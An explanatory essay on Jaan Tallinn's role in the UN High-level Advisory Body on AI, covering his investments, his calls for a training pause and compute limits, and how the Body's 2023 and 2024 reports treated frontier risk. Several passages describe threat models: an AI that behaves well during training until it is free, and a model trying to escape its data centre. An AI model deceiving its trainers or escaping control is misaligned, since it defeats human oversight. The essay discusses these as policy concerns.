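# Jaan Tallinn and the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI

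## How the Body was set up and why Tallinn's membership mattered

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Body), a group of 39 people, on 26 October 2023 to advise for one year on the international governance of AI. The Body wrote an interim report in December 2023 and a final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

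Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian software engineer who helped build Skype, was one of the 39 members. Tallinn is also a major funder of work on existential risk, which means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Tallinn is most concerned about the risk from AI, particularly frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI when the Body first met, but as of December 2026 it is several generations behind.

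The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), the official list from launch day, lists Tallinn as co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). No other member's affiliation on that list mentions existential risk, which is the simplest reason to ask what difference Tallinn's membership made.

### From a roadmap to a membership list

The idea of the Body predates ChatGPT. In June 2019 a UN panel of 20 experts on digital cooperation published its recommendations, and eight online round tables then discussed what to do with them. In the UN's 2020 *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, Guterres promised to set up an advisory body on global AI cooperation. Its members were to be states, UN entities, companies, universities and civil society groups, but three years later he appointed individuals instead.

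Two organisations that Tallinn co-founded took part in the AI round table. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, was one of its "champions", alongside Finland, France, UNESCO and two UN offices. CSER was in the wider group of "key constituents", as were DeepMind and OpenAI. According to FLI's *Global AI governance at the UN*, FLI and the other champions recommended creating the advisory body that Tallinn later joined.

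This is easy to overstate, because the purposes FLI gives for the 2020 recommendation do not include preventing extinction or loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The three purposes are to build capacity for developing and using AI, to bring under-represented countries and groups into the discussion, and to use AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

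Guterres took the plan up again on 12 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. The UN then accepted nominations from the public, including self-nominations, until 31 August, according to its *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. An early version of the plan, in the UN's *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, allowed for up to 32 experts. The terms of reference raised this to 38 members plus a "member Secretary", presumably Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology and the only person on the list with no country beside his name. The UN received more than 2,000 nominations and chose people from 33 countries, according to its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

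Guterres formally chose the members. In practice, Gill's office selected them with input from UNESCO and other UN organisations, according to a senior UN official cited in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023), a TIME report from the day of the launch.

Tallinn's nominator is not public. Nominations could come from member states or through the open call. The US government nominated Alondra Nelson through the State Department, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Alondra Nelson Named to U.N. High-Level Advisory Body on AI* (2023). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced Tallinn's appointment in its newsletter *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety* but named no nominator. The UN list has "Estonia" beside Tallinn's name, but it also has Zimbabwe beside James Manyika of Google and Albania beside Mira Murati of OpenAI, so the countries look like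 members' origins rather than their nominators. Estonia's government, FLI or CSER may have nominated Tallinn, or Tallinn may have self-nominated.

### The terms of reference

The Body's one-page mandate, printed as an annex to its final report, called for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to be a high-level analysis of options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations" on the functions, form and timelines of a new international agency for AI.

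The word "may" put an agency within the Body's remit, which is more than most advisory groups get, but left the members free not to recommend one. They discussed an agency and did not recommend it. Only governments could create one, and Gill told Henshall from the start that the Body's advice could shape an agency if the political will for it existed by the time of the UN summit planned for September 2024.

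Other clauses favoured a modest role. The Body was to avoid duplicating existing forums, build on existing UN entities, and "fully respect" both the way the UN is already organised and the prerogatives of countries, regions and industry in governing AI. International law recognises prerogatives of governments, but it is hard to say what prerogative a company has in governing its own technology, and the terms of reference do not define one. The mention of industry may have been only a courtesy to the firms whose staff the UN wanted to take part. Taken strictly, though, it would count against any proposal to limit which systems companies may build, and a member who wanted such limits would have been at odds with the mandate.

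Donors funded the Body from outside the UN's regular budget, and the United Nations appealed publicly for contributors. A small secretariat in Gill's office supported the members, who had two co-chairs and an executive committee. By the United Nations' account, the interim report took under two months, consultations with more than 2,000 people took five, and the final report took under three.

### What "majority consensus" means

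Members served in a personal capacity, so Murati did not speak for OpenAI, nor Tallinn for CSER. According to a notice at the start of the final report, the text represents "a majority consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". In the notice, the members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous".

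This makes it impossible to attribute any one sentence of the final report to Tallinn or any other member. A literal majority of 39 is 20, so as many as 19 members could have objected to a given paragraph and still had it published under their names. In practice the objections were probably fewer, because people who disagree with half of a document do not usually affirm broad agreement with it, but outsiders cannot tell which paragraphs were contentious.

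The same caution applies to what the final report leaves out. If a proposal Tallinn cared about is missing, he may have argued for it and lost, or thought it hopeless and kept quiet. Minutes of the meetings do not appear to be public. A passage in the conclusion is about as close as the members came to describing their disagreements. They recall hesitating between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and say that they resolved to do both, but not who was on which side.

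### The company Tallinn kept

Large AI companies were well represented. Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, co-chaired the body with Carme Artigas, who was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI at the time of the launch. Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton was Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists serving officials, including Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and He Ruimin, Singapore's chief AI officer. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law came from Beijing. Other members were Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan; Anna Abramova, who directs the AI centre at MGIMO, a university in Moscow; and Paolo Benanti, a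 Franciscan friar who teaches the ethics of technology in Rome.

Few other members shared Tallinn's professional interest in AI safety. Zeng's biography lists it among several research interests, and Nazneen Rajani had led research on safety and alignment at the AI company Hugging Face. But most members came to AI through other concerns. When one of them, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, was appointed, Trinity College Dublin published a statement in which Birhane complained that talk about AI dwells on "abstract potential and future benefits" while ignoring "actual concrete harms", which fall mostly on people at the margins of society. Birhane was criticizing commercial hype and did not mention extinction, but a preference for concrete present harms over abstract future prospects is awkward for anyone who worries mainly about a future catastrophe.

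Guterres set a similar tone at the launch. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he listed the harms as misinformation, bias, surveillance, fraud and other violations of human rights. He added that, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", it was already clear that AI in the wrong hands could erode trust in institutions, divide societies and put democracy at risk.

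That clause is milder than a snub to people like Tallinn, though some readers will take it as one. Guterres declined to discuss the scenarios in a short speech but did not call them false, and one of the three tasks he gave the Body was to reach a shared understanding of risks, with no kind of risk excluded. New India Abroad's *UN Secretary-General calls for AI watchdog* (2023) reports that in June he had called the alarm bells over generative AI "deafening" and loudest from its own developers, which sounds much closer to Tallinn. But he said this at a briefing on information integrity on digital platforms and may have been talking about disinformation, so it is unclear whether he had become less worried about the scenarios by the time of the launch. The launch speech does show that Guterres, who appointed the Body, wanted to emphasize misuse, inequality and development.

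Tallinn was not a co-chair or a co-rapporteur, the posts with an obvious role in drafting. The two co-rapporteurs were the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

### Tallinn's work and money

Before Skype, Tallinn was a founding engineer of Kazaa, a file-sharing program. He later invested through the firms Ambient Sound Investments and Metaplanet, and became involved with the two organisations from the 2020 round table, CSER and FLI. CSER is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. FLI does more campaigning, and in the weeks around the Body's launch it was calling on American lawmakers to license AI development. The UN listed Tallinn under CSER, the more academic of the two affiliations. For a Singapore conference on AI that December, SCAI's *Jaan TALLINN* (2023) instead lists him as "Co-Founder, Future of Life Institute".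 It also shows that he was on the board of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, while the Body was sitting.

Tallinn had earlier served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as had Virginia Dignum, another of the Body's 39 members.

Money set Tallinn apart from other safety-minded experts. Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that $51 million in grants reached recipients in 2024, the year of the final report, and that another $2 million went to administration and software. The total exceeded the minimum Tallinn had pledged in 2020, which was to give each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. The lowest price in 2024 was $2,100, making the minimum $42 million. The five-year pledge ended that year, but Tallinn kept giving. By the end of March 2025, Tallinn had made over $4 million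 in further grants and promised at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which makes grants on the advice of panels of evaluators.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* sorts all 89 organisations that the fund recommended in that round by subject, based on their websites. Of the roughly $34 million in the round, 86% went to AI. Some of the money may not have been Tallinn's, but the split is a fair guide to what the fund supports.

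### The investments in DeepMind and Anthropic

Tallinn has also invested in companies that build frontier AI. The World Economic Forum's *Jaan Tallinn* describes Tallinn as an early investor in Anthropic and in DeepMind, which is now part of Google. Tallinn was also an investor director at DeepMind and joined Anthropic's first large funding round. Critics ask how someone can warn that a technology might end humanity and also help fund it. They argue that an early investment by someone known for worrying about AI looks like an endorsement and makes the investor less free to criticise the company later. At least one other person in the same circles turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for roughly these reasons.

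In an online discussion, Tallinn answered critics of the policy of, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found ordinary venture capital if he had refused. He added that his giving rises and falls with his wealth, and that AI shares presumably do best when AI advances fastest, which is also when safety work most needs funding. He granted that the criticism is fair when applied to the general policy rather than his single investment, since a whole class of worried investors might well make a difference. At the time, he had hesitated for fear of signalling approval. He still did not think that a world without his investment would obviously have been better, though he allowed that the difference might yet show.

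The point about venture capital is fairly strong for Anthropic, and one of the critics came to accept it. It doesn't address the signal an investment sends, which depends on who invests, not on whether someone else would have. The argument about worlds where AI advances very quickly has a weakness that Tallinn partly conceded. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so in such a world the money may still be locked up when it is most needed.

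The narrower issue for the Body was that some members had a stake in the industry whose rules they were advising on. When reporters raised conflicts of interest before the launch, the UN official whom Henshall cites replied that "impartiality will come about organically" once the various interests were together on the table. That depends on members' interests being disclosed, and the biography of Tallinn that the United Nations published mentions the DeepMind role and angel investing through Metaplanet, but not Anthropic. Still, the Anthropic stake probably conflicted with Tallinn's public support for strict limits on frontier AI, since such limits would be expensive for anyone who owns part of a company building it.

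## What Tallinn argued for before and during the Body's term

Tallinn said very little in public about the Body while he served on it. He said much more about AI policy in general, in interviews and in open letters he signed. FLI also published its own positions, which Tallinn did not necessarily share. His interviews are not a record of what he told the Body's other 38 members.

### Two remarks about the Body

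Both remarks come from an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold in spring 2024, about halfway through the Body's term. Hsu asked how anyone could slow AI down when even deaths from nuclear tests had not slowed the nuclear arms race. Tallinn said he had no easy answers, but that politicians who understood the problem had become easier to find since ChatGPT. He mentioned the Body as one of several international efforts and added, "we'll see what happens there". He also said the Body existed because of OpenAI's recent models, though Guterres had first promised it in 2020.

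Later in the interview, Tallinn said he was shifting from funding safety research, which he had done for over a decade, to "more direct action". His examples were backing teams that work on provably safe AI, promoting laws on frontier AI, and sitting on the Body. He did not say what he was proposing to the other members or how they responded. "We'll see" sounds as if he had modest expectations, though he said it in passing in a conversation about other things.

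Tallinn does not mention the Body in *Will AI take over?*, written answers he gave the CogX technology festival in 2024. The published descriptions of his two-part interview on the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You do not refer to it either, though he may have mentioned it in the recordings.

### From preparing to regulate to asking for a pause

In a 2019 interview with Palladium, *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*, Tallinn said governments should prepare to regulate large concentrations of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. He did not want them to start regulating yet and was not sure they ever should.

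He also doubted that governments could learn fast enough. His median guess for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, was the 2040s. If it were only ten years away, he said, trying to get governments up to speed would be "pretty much hopeless". By 2024 he thought AGI might be only years away, but he was still serving on a UN committee. He explained to Hsu that each striking new AI release uses up some of the time left but also makes people more willing to act.

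GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023. Tallinn says FLI's leaders discussed a response on a call on 21 March, and Chace dates their open letter to 22 March in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*. Tallinn and the other signatories called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs would not. They did not ask for a halt to other AI research.

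That April, Tallinn explained the reasons for the letter in *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that many people, including some in the labs, were privately worried, and FLI wanted each of them to know that the others were too. He added that lab leaders had said they might need to slow down at some point but had never said when, so the letter proposed doing so now.

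The six-month figure was repeatedly added to and removed from the drafts. It was finally kept because of what people would learn if labs refused. If labs rejected an indefinite pause, everyone could say that a short one would have been easy. If they could not manage even six months, no one could say that, and if they did pause, the world would know that it could. Six months was also too short for China to catch up with the United States, which answered an obvious objection.

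According to Chace, Tallinn acknowledged that he wanted a longer pause than the letter called for, perhaps an indefinite one, because six months was unlikely to be enough to make large language models provably safe.

According to an online biography, Tallinn signed a second statement in May 2023, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no proposed measures, so people who opposed a pause could sign it too.

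### Why Tallinn worries about training

Most AI regulation governs who may deploy a system and for what purpose. Tallinn told Hsu that regulating use is the more manageable problem, because societies have experience constraining the uses of new technologies. He was more worried about what happens while a company is still training a system.

His argument starts from how developers make large language models. They train a network on an enormous amount of text until it predicts the text well, rather than writing the rules it follows, and only then find out what it can do. Tallinn calls this "summon and tame". The taming is further training, in which people reward answers they like. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that this works on a weak system but might not work for long as systems get stronger.

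Tallinn thought taming had another weakness. Training selects systems by their behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same good behaviour. In the worst case, a system works out that it is being trained and behaves well until it is free to do something else. Tallinn compared training with evolution, which selected humans for having offspring but gave them a bundle of urges instead of that goal, so people in a modern environment often do something else.

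He also thought that a disaster might begin before any release. He found the most obvious threshold to be AI that develops new AI better than human researchers can, since the most capable systems would then appear without human help. More speculatively, he suggested to Hsu that training data might lead a model to simulate an agent that tries to break out of the data centre. He said GPT-4 had helped him set up his own firewall, so it already contained the relevant knowledge.

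That last scenario is hard to reconcile with ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model only predicts the next piece of a fixed text and has no tools to act with. It fits later stages better, where models run code. Tallinn called the scenario "pure speculation" and said his complaint was that nobody could guarantee it wasn't happening.

In April 2023, Tallinn estimated a 1% to 50% chance of a disaster that ends all life for each tenfold increase in training compute, with such increases coming every 6 to 18 months. He took the geometric mean, about 7%, and concluded that after "5 or 6" more increases humanity would be more likely dead than not. That is a miscalculation, because at 7% each, six increases give a total risk of 35%, and it takes ten to pass 50%. His case for stopping would be much the same at 35%. He gave no derivation for the 1% to 50% range, so it is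 best read as a statement of how unsure he was.

### Why one company cannot stop, and why states come in

Tallinn praised OpenAI's Sam Altman for speaking openly about the dangers of AI and said Anthropic had a much stronger safety culture than DeepMind or OpenAI. He did not think the people running the leading labs were careless, but he called the differences between the labs "second order" compared with the risk that all of them were taking.

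Anthropic argues that it should train frontier models because researchers can do the most useful safety work only on the most capable systems. Tallinn found this reasonable up to a point, but he saw competition as the problem, because a lab that reasons this way has to keep up with its rivals, and every lab can tell itself that a worse one will get there first. When his host raised a leaked fundraising document, in which Anthropic reportedly planned to spend heavily on much larger models, Tallinn declined to confirm it because he was an investor and board observer. He said that, if accurate, it was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed". Hsu later asked whether he visited Anthropic to tell its chief executive to stop. Tallinn said he didn't try, because it wouldn't work.

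An outside authority would have to stop everyone at once, and for that it would need something it could see and count, such as compute. Algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but as Tallinn pointed out in Palladium, large numbers of processors and the electricity they draw are visible even to satellites. By 2023 he had a second reason to focus on compute, because training a frontier model had become so expensive that only a few organisations could do it.

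Tallinn compared controlling AI to controlling nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes a lot of energy and is fairly conspicuous, while the spread of the enriched material is much harder to control. He argued that training a model is also energy-intensive and conspicuous, but a finished model is much harder to control because it fits on ordinary storage, so governments should step in at the training stage.

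Tallinn thought one government would be enough only while all the leading labs were in one country. In April 2023 he thought this was nearly true but would change within about two years, as compute became cheaper and developers in Europe and China caught up. After that, he thought the world would need international agreements on compute like those for nuclear technology. He did not say which institution should run them, and he did not call for a new UN agency in any of his long interviews from 2023 and 2024.

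### Objections

One objection is that rivals will not comply. Tallinn first answered in 2023 that China was not racing as hard as the American labs were racing each other, and that its government would not tolerate a company releasing something it could not control. By his own two-year estimate, this answer covered only the short term. Chace raises the harder cases of North Korea, Russia, criminal groups and rogue billionaires. Tallinn accepted that military action against a lab might one day be necessary. He also argued that racing is suicidal no matter who else is racing, and compared it to killing your own family because a murderer is on the way to kill them. The analogy assumes that building the system means certain death. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, which is well within Tallinn's own range, and who fears a rival's victory more, could still prefer to race.

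If labs pause training while manufacturers keep selling chips, the labs could use all the new hardware as soon as the pause ends and skip several model sizes at once. This is a problem for Tallinn because he thinks each increase in size is dangerous and wants time to study each generation. His replies mostly concern a related problem, the spread of capability to more groups. He guessed that after two years of chip sales, between 10 and 100 organisations, probably nearer 10, could train a successor to GPT-4. A pause would at least give people time to make AI safe, or to work out how to prevent dangerous projects once hardware is cheap. It would not prevent the sudden jump in model size, but a cap on training compute with no end date would for as long as it held, and Tallinn did hope for a cap.

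One objection to an indefinite pause is that it would delay benefits AI might bring, such as curing diseases and ending poverty. Tallinn replied that existing models would keep improving without larger training runs, and that a future with safe AI would be so good that it was worth waiting for. When his host on The Cognitive Revolution complained that he offered no path to safety, he compared humanity to a cancer patient with a bad but not hopeless prognosis. He could name useful research, such as studying how existing models work internally and testing new ones repeatedly during training, but he could not name a result that would allow the pause to end.

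**Present harms matter more.** Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) answered the one-sentence statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They agreed that recent progress in AI brought new risks, but argued that a "global priority" should be among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces, and questioned whether extinction from AI qualified. Tallinn does not address this objection in the interviews, but a remark he made in 2019 suggests a reply. He said that Facebook's algorithms, which made users more extreme and so more likely to click, were already a small case of machines harming people in pursuit of a goal. On that view, present and future harms have a common cause. Some of the measures he wanted, such as liability, would also help people whom AI harms today. But a common cause doesn't settle how to divide limited money and political attention between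 present and future harms.

### What FLI said to the UN

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dealt with the UN in its own name. In March 2023, seven months before Amandeep Singh Gill's office began running the Body, FLI sent Gill its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), which fed into negotiations on a UN agreement about digital technology. FLI's staff included a "UN Representative", Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who was the contact for a consultation of AI organisations on the same agreement. FLI lists DeepMind, Brookings and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the participants.

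None of this was advice to the Body, which did not yet exist, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not appear to have published a submission to it later. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (September 2023), its closest statement in time, proposed an international declaration on AI safety and a plan for the months after the summit. Tallinn personally signed the pause letter, but there is no similar evidence that he endorsed these papers, though he sat on FLI's board and may well have agreed with all of them.

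### The measures Tallinn wanted

On Manifold, Tallinn named six policy priorities from his website. A critic later told him they were too soft. The critic argued that a committee with a veto might do little, because companies had repeatedly overruled or restructured supposedly independent boards, and that an off switch would be complicated to enforce. Tallinn replied that the list was out of date and passed the criticism on to the people revising it.

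The list below combines those priorities with what he asked for in 2023 and in the CogX answers, which he may have written after the Body had finished.

- A pause of at least six months, and preferably much longer, in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- Registration of all AI labs in the United States, followed by a ban on models that take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train.
- International agreements on compute, on the model of nuclear controls.
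- Government power to slow or stop dangerous training runs, for example any run larger than all previous ones.
- Proof of safety before a high-risk run, through formal mathematics or an analysis of how separate faults could combine into an accident.
- Certified data centres for frontier training, ideally with safety limits in the hardware.
- A committee, broadly representative of the world's public, whose approval any project with a significant risk would need.
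- Limits on how fast AI systems may run, since they could become a million times faster than people.
- A global off switch. In one version, chips would need a regular supply of signed codes and would shut down without them.
- Legal liability for developers and users, and labels so that nobody mistakes a machine's output for a person's.

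## How concerns about the most advanced AI fared in the two reports

The Body came closer to Tallinn's list of measures in its interim report of December 2023 than in its final report nine months later. Neither report contains a pause or a cap on training. In the interim report, the members included enforcement and off-switches among the tasks of a future international system, but in the final report they left most of those tasks to an agency that they did not recommend creating.

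### The interim report

In the *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), the members dealt with the gravest risks briefly. They noted concern about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI", which might threaten humanity's existence, and added in brackets that people disagree about whether and how to assess such threats. The sentence closes a paragraph mostly about autonomous weapons and police surveillance. Later, they wrote that nobody could rule out "rogue AI escaping control", which they mentioned alongside easier access to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

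The advisory body called a complete list of AI risks "a fool's errand" and instead sorted them by who or what they might harm: individuals, groups, society, the economy, ecosystems, and values. Loss of control has no entry of its own in that scheme. This may be a side effect of the method, because a risk to everyone doesn't single out a vulnerable group.

The institutional proposals went further than the discussion of risk. The members set out seven functions for an international system, ordered by "hardness", which is roughly how much authority each would need. The softest was regular scientific assessment. The sixth was to monitor risks, collect incident reports and coordinate emergency responses, and the seventh was to hold states and companies to agreed norms. The members wrote that they could not rule out a need for binding global rules and enforcement.

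They also split the functions into 15 smaller tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. Four matter most for frontier AI:

- Grading existing and upcoming models by risk, with "untenable" as the top grade (6 to 12 months).
- Enforcement, including ways to settle disputes and assign liability (36 months).
- An emergency response capacity with "off-switches and other stabilization measures" (36 months).
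- Monitoring and verifying that the design, deployment and use of AI systems comply with international law (36 months).

The first and last could apply to a system before its release, when Tallinn thought the worst dangers arise. But the members did not explain who would hold the off-switches or what the switches would turn off, and the longest estimate in the table was 36 months. They also left it to readers to suggest what should trigger a red line (an agreed limit on what AI may do or on what kinds of AI may be built) and how to enforce it.

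### What the members asked experts in 2024

Between the two reports, the Body held "deep dive" discussions with more than 500 experts. An annex to the final report lists 19 sessions from 29 March to 24 May 2024, on subjects including education, children, agriculture, faith, gender, health and the future of work. None was devoted to loss of control or frontier AI, though experts may still have discussed these in the three sessions on peace and security, the two on standards or the one on open-source AI. The interim report's list of planned topics did not include loss of control either, so the omission dates from the Body's first two months.

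The Body also requested a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check. From 13 to 25 May 2024, Gill's office asked experts how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. It received answers from 348 people in 68 countries, about half of them from Western Europe, North America and a few allied countries. The respondents rated 14 kinds of harm on a five-point scale. These are the shares who chose "concerned" or "very concerned":

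| Kind of harm | Share |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity, such as disinformation | 78% |
| Use of AI in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors, such as terrorists | 72% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% |

The 42% (26% concerned and 16% very concerned) is for the item that gave "loss of human control over autonomous agents" as an example. That item ranked thirteenth of the 14. Respondents from the Western group gave it their lowest average score, 2.95 out of 5, compared with 3.28 among all other respondents. Malicious use, the other main frontier-risk concern, ranked fourth, though that item also covered ordinary crime.

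The Pulse Check provides little information about longer-run risk, because it covered only the 18 months to November 2025. An expert who expected AI to escape human control in 2032, with terrible results, could truthfully have answered "not concerned". Tallinn, who thought in 2024 that AGI might be only years away, could have given a middling answer without contradicting himself. The item also mixed small harms with enormous ones, since it covered both agents that deceive a customer and agents that nobody can shut down. 42% is arguably rather high for an 18-month forecast.

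Gill's office drew up the invitation list from its own contacts and the Body's, including people from the deep dives, and then added others through referrals. This biased the sample, because there had been no deep dive on loss of control and specialists in it therefore had one fewer way to be invited. The members reported the low ranking without emphasizing it. They wrote that fewer than half of the experts were concerned about unintended harms, and that one in six of those who were very concerned expected agents, AI systems that act on their own, to bring some of the biggest surprises by 2025.

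### Pressure from governments

The harder functions in the interim report met resistance. Members reported feedback that states would first have to take on treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for such functions. Some international and civil society organisations, however, wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

In its comments on the UN AI Advisory Body interim report, the US government called any proposal for new UN panels, funds or mechanisms premature. It argued that climate scientists had already agreed on a good deal before governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), while AI researchers disagree even about what evidence should support a claim about future systems. It said a panel on AI would therefore reflect "the particular intuitions of the selected experts". This is a fair worry about forecasts of extinction, but a panel can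 also report disagreement, and the Body later asked for one that would identify uncertainties as well as consensus.

The members recommended a panel and a fund despite these comments, so American opposition cannot fully explain why they did not recommend an agency.

### The seven recommendations

In September 2024 the Body recommended the following:

1. **A scientific panel** of independent experts, which would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also issue ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks.
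2. **A policy dialogue** among governments and others, twice a year. States could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of their agencies.
3. **A standards exchange** to keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems.
4. **A capacity development network** of training centres, which would also offer compute and data.
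5. **A global fund** to help countries that cannot afford AI resources. Part of the money could go to testing tools and safety work.
6. **A data framework** with common principles for AI training data.
7. **An AI office** in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

Concerns about frontier risk appear mainly in the first two. They appear again in the plans for the AI office, where the members proposed "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" as an initial priority for the dialogue. A risk threshold is a level of danger at which a developer or government must act, such as by adding safeguards or stopping. Thresholds would be the natural starting point for anyone who wanted limits on frontier AI, but the members proposed only that governments discuss them and did not suggest any specific ones.

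In a footnote to the dialogue, the members went further and gave examples of stricter rules that participants might debate, including "prohibitions on the development of uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems". Because this ban would cover development, it would apply before anyone used the system. This example is probably the closest that the final report comes to Tallinn's position.

The third recommendation could matter later. The members wrote that safety standards, once formal, might give an eventual agency something to monitor and verify.

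Recommendations 4 and 5 would spread compute more widely, while Tallinn wanted governments to limit it. These aims conflict less than they seem to, because the members had small and medium-sized models in mind, for uses such as training farmers in their own languages. They wrote that they hoped to make a world with many such models more likely than one where a shrinking number of companies build ever larger models. Tallinn would presumably have welcomed that, though the members' reasons had more to do with concentrated economic power than with loss of control.

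The Body took a firm position on military AI. Its members called clear red lines essential, said that machines should not make decisions to kill, and urged states to complete a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. This position was easier to take because 120 states already supported a treaty.

### The agency the Body did not recommend

The members ended the substantive part of the UN final report with a discussion of an international AI agency, which their terms of reference had allowed them to propose. They began by saying they had met people who expected boundless benefits from AI and people who feared "division and unemployment, and even extinction". In the executive summary's version of this passage, a footnote to "extinction" cites the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that Tallinn had signed.

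In the interim report, the members raised the existential threat in their own survey of risks. In the final report, they attributed the fear to people they had consulted and neither endorsed nor rejected it. They wrote that they did not know which future was more likely and had "focused on the near-term opportunities and risks, based on science". That is a reasonable way to limit a one-year project but a weaker reason to set longer-term risks aside, because uncertainty about a very large harm can itself justify preparing for it. The members had made nearly the same point when they invoked the precautionary principle in the interim report.

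The Advisory Body gave two main reasons from its consultations for not recommending an agency. Nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement, and governments had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". The second reason would hold even if someone had made that case. The Advisory Body also wanted proposals that governments could carry out within a year, which almost rules out an agency that needs a treaty.

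Then they described what might change their minds. Possible thresholds for creating an agency included:

- the prospect that someone would develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems;
- the deployment of systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said was not present in the AI systems of the time.

These conditions are vague. The "prospect" of uncontrollable AI could mean that serious people think it possible, but then the condition was arguably satisfied before the Body first met. It could also mean that a particular company is about to build such a system, but then there may be no time to negotiate a treaty. The members suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question and left any decision to governments. They did not say what evidence would count or who would declare that a threshold had been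 crossed.

The Advisory Body warned that because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, governments that wait for a threat to appear may act too late. It recommended continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue. These would help governments notice a threat, but would help much less with responding to it if enforcement takes the three years the body estimated in 2023. One precedent it cited, the ban on chemical weapons, took far longer. The body traced that ban from the Hague Conventions of 1899 to a full treaty in 1993.

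Their other precedents are more encouraging for supporters of limits on research. In 1975, biologists working on gene-splicing tied the required containment to the estimated risk, and essentially ruled out some experiments that nobody could guarantee to contain. The members also cited restrictions on human cloning as the kind of red line that AI research might one day need.

The members were less enthusiastic about the nuclear comparison, which Tallinn relied on. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers states help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for guarantees that they will not use it to build weapons. The members objected that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, while weaponised AI would be neither. Tallinn's argument was about training, though, and they can both be right, because a finished model may be cheap to misuse even if the next one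 is still very expensive to train. The members made much the same distinction in another footnote, though not in their discussion of the IAEA. They observed that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems, "arguably the most important to control", get more expensive.

The final report describes a future agency that could set safety standards, monitor AI systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states keep their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. This list includes most of the harder functions from the interim report, but it omits the off-switches and any explicit power to stop a company from training a model.

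### Where the text overlaps with Tallinn's measures

Every overlap has at least one plausible source other than Tallinn. Guterres, for example, said in 2023 that he would favour an AI agency and suggested the IAEA as a model, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

| What Tallinn wanted | Nearest text from the Body | Another possible source |
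|---|---|---|
| International agreements on compute, like nuclear controls | A possible agency that draws partly on the IAEA, with no limits on compute | Guterres's own suggestion |
| Power to stop dangerous training runs | A ban on developing uncontrollable AI, as a topic for debate | Limits on gene-splicing and human cloning |
| Proof of safety before a high-risk run | Talks on risk thresholds and safety frameworks | The new national AI safety institutes |
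| A global off switch | "Off-switches" in the interim report only | The interim report's survey of governance research |
| A veto for a committee representing the world's public | A dialogue that could be open to all states, with no veto | The UN's universal membership |
| Liability, and labels on machine output | Liability schemes (interim report) and standards for identifying synthetic media (final report) | Consultations on accountability and disinformation |
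| A pause, a compute cap, registration of labs, certified data centres, speed limits for AI | Nothing comparable | None needed |

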